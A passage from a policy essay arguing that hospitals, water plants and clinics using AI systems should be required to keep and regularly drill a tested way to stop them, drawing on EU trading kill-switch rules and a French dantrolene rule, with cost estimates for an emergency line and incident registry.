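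In December the six signatories agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If the standards included a time limit for withdrawing a faulty model, hospitals would know how long they would have to manage alone.

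Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is even vaguer about stopping systems. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". The prime minister told a parliamentary committee that there must be control "at every level" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). That could include hospitals and water plants, but nobody has yet said who would have to do what.

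### The trading rule

The nearest existing duty on each user comes from finance. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it connects to. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything.

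The duty falls on the firm that uses the algorithm. The European Commission explains in its introduction to the rule that a firm should understand the risks of its algorithms whether it wrote or bought them. Under the same rule, the hospital using the prescription assistant would have to be able to withdraw every order waiting at the pharmacy, even though another company built the model.

Once a year the firm must assess itself and write what the European Commission calls a validation report. Its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies. As part of the assessment, the firm stress-tests its trading systems and their controls, including the kill function, at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. The hospital could copy this by testing its block while the assistant sends practice orders at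 double its busiest rate, because a stop that works when there are few orders may fail when there are many.

The regulation also requires a limit on how often a strategy can repeat itself. When the strategy reaches the limit, the system switches off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Such a limit might have halted Knight Capital's router within minutes.

The trading rule has weaknesses as a model for AI sites. Cancelling orders does not reverse trades that have already gone through, and firms largely assess themselves. They also have compliance departments, which a small clinic does not. It is hard to tell how much the rule has achieved, because when a firm cancels its orders in time, there is no disaster to investigate.

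### Where the AI rules fall short

The French dantrolene rule makes a useful comparison because one short document covers most of what a site has to do.

| Rule | Who must hold the remedy | Time limit | Drill | Inspection | Named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French dantrolene rule | Every site that gives anaesthetics | Immediate for the first half of the stock | Yearly check that staff know where it is and how to use it | State inspectors | Yes |
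| EU trading rule | Every firm that trades by algorithm | Immediate | Yearly stress test | Yearly report by the firm, which regulators can request | No, but compliance staff must be able to reach whoever controls the kill function |
| EU AI Act, from 2027 or 2028 | Provider supplies the stop, and deployer must suspend use | None in minutes | None | Market surveillance authorities | Deployer assigns overseers |
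| NIST framework | Any organisation that adopts it | None | None | None | Responsibilities assigned |
| Montana bill as introduced | Deployers at critical infrastructure | "Reasonable" | Yearly review, and testing | None | None |
| Montana act as passed | Nobody | None | None | None | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nobody | For reports only | None | States receive reports | None |
| White House accord | Nobody | None | None | Auditors hired by the developers | None |

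No AI rule in force in December 2026 requires the hospital or the water plant to keep and test a way to stop its AI system. The AI Act will partly fill the gap on keeping one, but Articles 14 and 26 don't require a test that would reveal that the pharmacist's password doesn't open the control that blocks the assistant.

AI sites differ widely in how long they have to shut down or roll back a system, so a law could require each site to calculate its own time limit, record the calculation, and meet the limit in a timed drill once a year. It could also require a named person to keep the shutdown or rollback working. That person need not be the one who uses it, since the staff on duty may change every shift, as a hospital's duty pharmacist does.

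Inspection could be quick. Inspectors already visit hospitals and water companies, and they could ask whoever is on duty to block the AI system, then watch a test order fail. AI sites are easier to inspect than operating theatres in this respect, because the ordering system records when the block began and when it rejected the order. An inspector could check those records from an office and visit only a sample of sites.

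Auditors of the developers can't replace this check, because they would never see how a hospital had connected the model to its pharmacy. They also depend on the companies that hire them. The question "Who audits the AI auditors?" appears in the summary of *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an article by the head of a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in the answer.

### Who should pay

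The deployer should pay for the stop at its own site, because it decides what the system can access and gains from the work the system saves. If the stop makes an AI system too expensive to run safely, the deployer should learn this before connecting the system to the pumps. A town too poor to pay for the controller may need a public grant, but subsidising every site would be a mistake because it would give deployers less reason to limit what their systems can do.

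Sites would need to share an emergency line, because none would use it often enough to run one alone. Staff who had just seen a strange order could call to ask whether other sites had reported the same fault and get help stopping the system. Keeping two specialists on duty at all hours takes about ten people. At a hypothetical $200,000 a year each, they would cost $2 million a year, or $200 per site if 10,000 sites shared the line. The MH hotline costs far less because its specialists are volunteers. But volunteers could hardly know thousands of different AI systems, so the line would also need a contact at each developer who answers at night.

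Developers are the obvious people to fund such a line, because they have the money and can see faults across all their customers. But MHAUS's dependence on the maker of dantrolene shows how such funding can create a conflict of interest, and for AI the incentive runs the other way. The drug company earned more when hospitals stocked more dantrolene, whereas an AI provider loses revenue whenever a customer switches its system off. Advisers paid by the provider may be too slow to recommend a stop, or too quick to blame the hospital's own software. Developers should therefore pay through a levy they do not control, perhaps in proportion to what they earn from deployers, and an independent body should run the line.

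The same body could keep a registry of incidents. Existing reporting duties are too narrow to supply one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern the most serious dangers from the largest developers' models, so neither would cover a series of wrong kidney doses at one hospital. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office, but a faulty update would not count as an attack. The AI Act's reports will be more useful once they begin, although a deployer must tell the provider about a serious incident first.

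A registry that collected only disasters would have the same bias as a news search, so sites should also report stops that worked, false alarms and the number of tasks their systems carried out. At present no hospital can compare its expected rate of serious events with the rate at which a stop breaks even. Suppose 1,000 hospitals reported 100 serious events in a year. Each hospital could then expect one event every ten years. If every fault were slow, that would be too few to justify the hospital's $6,000 stop, which breaks even at one event every 20 months. But if five of the 100 events were fast faults, the stop would break even at about one event every 32 years and would be well worth having.

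Insurers could use the same figures to offer lower premiums to sites that pass a timed drill. But they would probably be poor hosts for the registry, because they see claims rather than near misses and have commercial reasons to keep their data private. A hospital may also hesitate to tell its insurer about a mistake. The state can compel reports and protect the people who make them, but it is usually too slow to run the telephone line. A sensible division would have the state collect the levy and require the reports, while the independent body runs the line and publishes the results. Because sites will stop reporting honest mistakes if they might be punished for them, the independent body should not pass those reports to anyone who might punish the site.

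### The case against a duty on every site

A fair objection is that a legal duty often produces documents instead of readiness. Montana's act requires little more than documents. In medicine, for example, a Missouri hospital said it followed MHAUS's guidelines while its pharmacy held no dantrolene. An AI site required to keep a shutdown or rollback ready might likewise write a procedure, file it and never look at it again.

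The best remedy is to require a result, such as a test order being refused within the site's own time limit. This would not end the problem, because a manager could hold the drill on an easy night or set a limit generous enough to be sure of meeting it. But a drill would still show whether the block works at all, which a written policy cannot do.

The burden on small users is a more serious objection, and European legislators accepted a version of it when they amended the AI Act in 2026. The Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The amendment weakened this to a duty to take measures to support that understanding, partly because of the cost to smaller firms. If a training duty was too much for those firms, yearly drills and keeping a tested older version may be too.

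The critics seem to be right about the full package at a small clinic. Suppose the clinic's assistant sends 20 orders a day and a fault makes one in 50 wrong, the same proportion as at the hospital. During a three-hour wait for the provider, the clinic would send 0.05 wrong doses on average, a loss of $500 at $10,000 each. Spending $4,000 a year on readiness would pay only if the clinic had eight such faults a year. But a simple block on the assistant's account might cost $100 a year to maintain and test, and would cover its cost even if a fault occurred only once in five years. The law could require the block wherever an assistant sends orders by itself, and require the expensive parts only at sites where faults are fast or the harm is large.

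The duty should depend on what the AI system can do without a person's approval, much as the dantrolene rule depends on which drugs a site uses. A dentist whose system only suggests appointment times would have no duty. A clinic whose system writes prescriptions could also be exempt if a doctor approved each one, which would be a good outcome as long as the doctor really read them. Many doctors would probably stop reading them carefully after a few hundred correct ones, so the exemption should require the clinic to test doctors with an occasional fake prescription that contains an error.

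Some deployers might give up useful AI systems rather than comply, as some American clinics went without succinylcholine to avoid buying dantrolene. That would be a loss if the system was preventing errors that tired doctors make, so the basic duty should be cheap to meet. A clinic would have little reason to abandon a valuable assistant to save $100 a year, but it might reasonably do so if it had to find $4,000.

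Others would prefer to wait until we know how often AI systems fail. For the clinic, and perhaps the hospital, there is a good case for starting with the registry and deciding on the expensive duties in a few years. The water plant should not wait, because its switch would pay for itself even if serious failures happened only once in 40 years. Montana's original bill would have been a reasonable start there if it had replaced "a reasonable amount of time" with a time limit based on the plant's tank.
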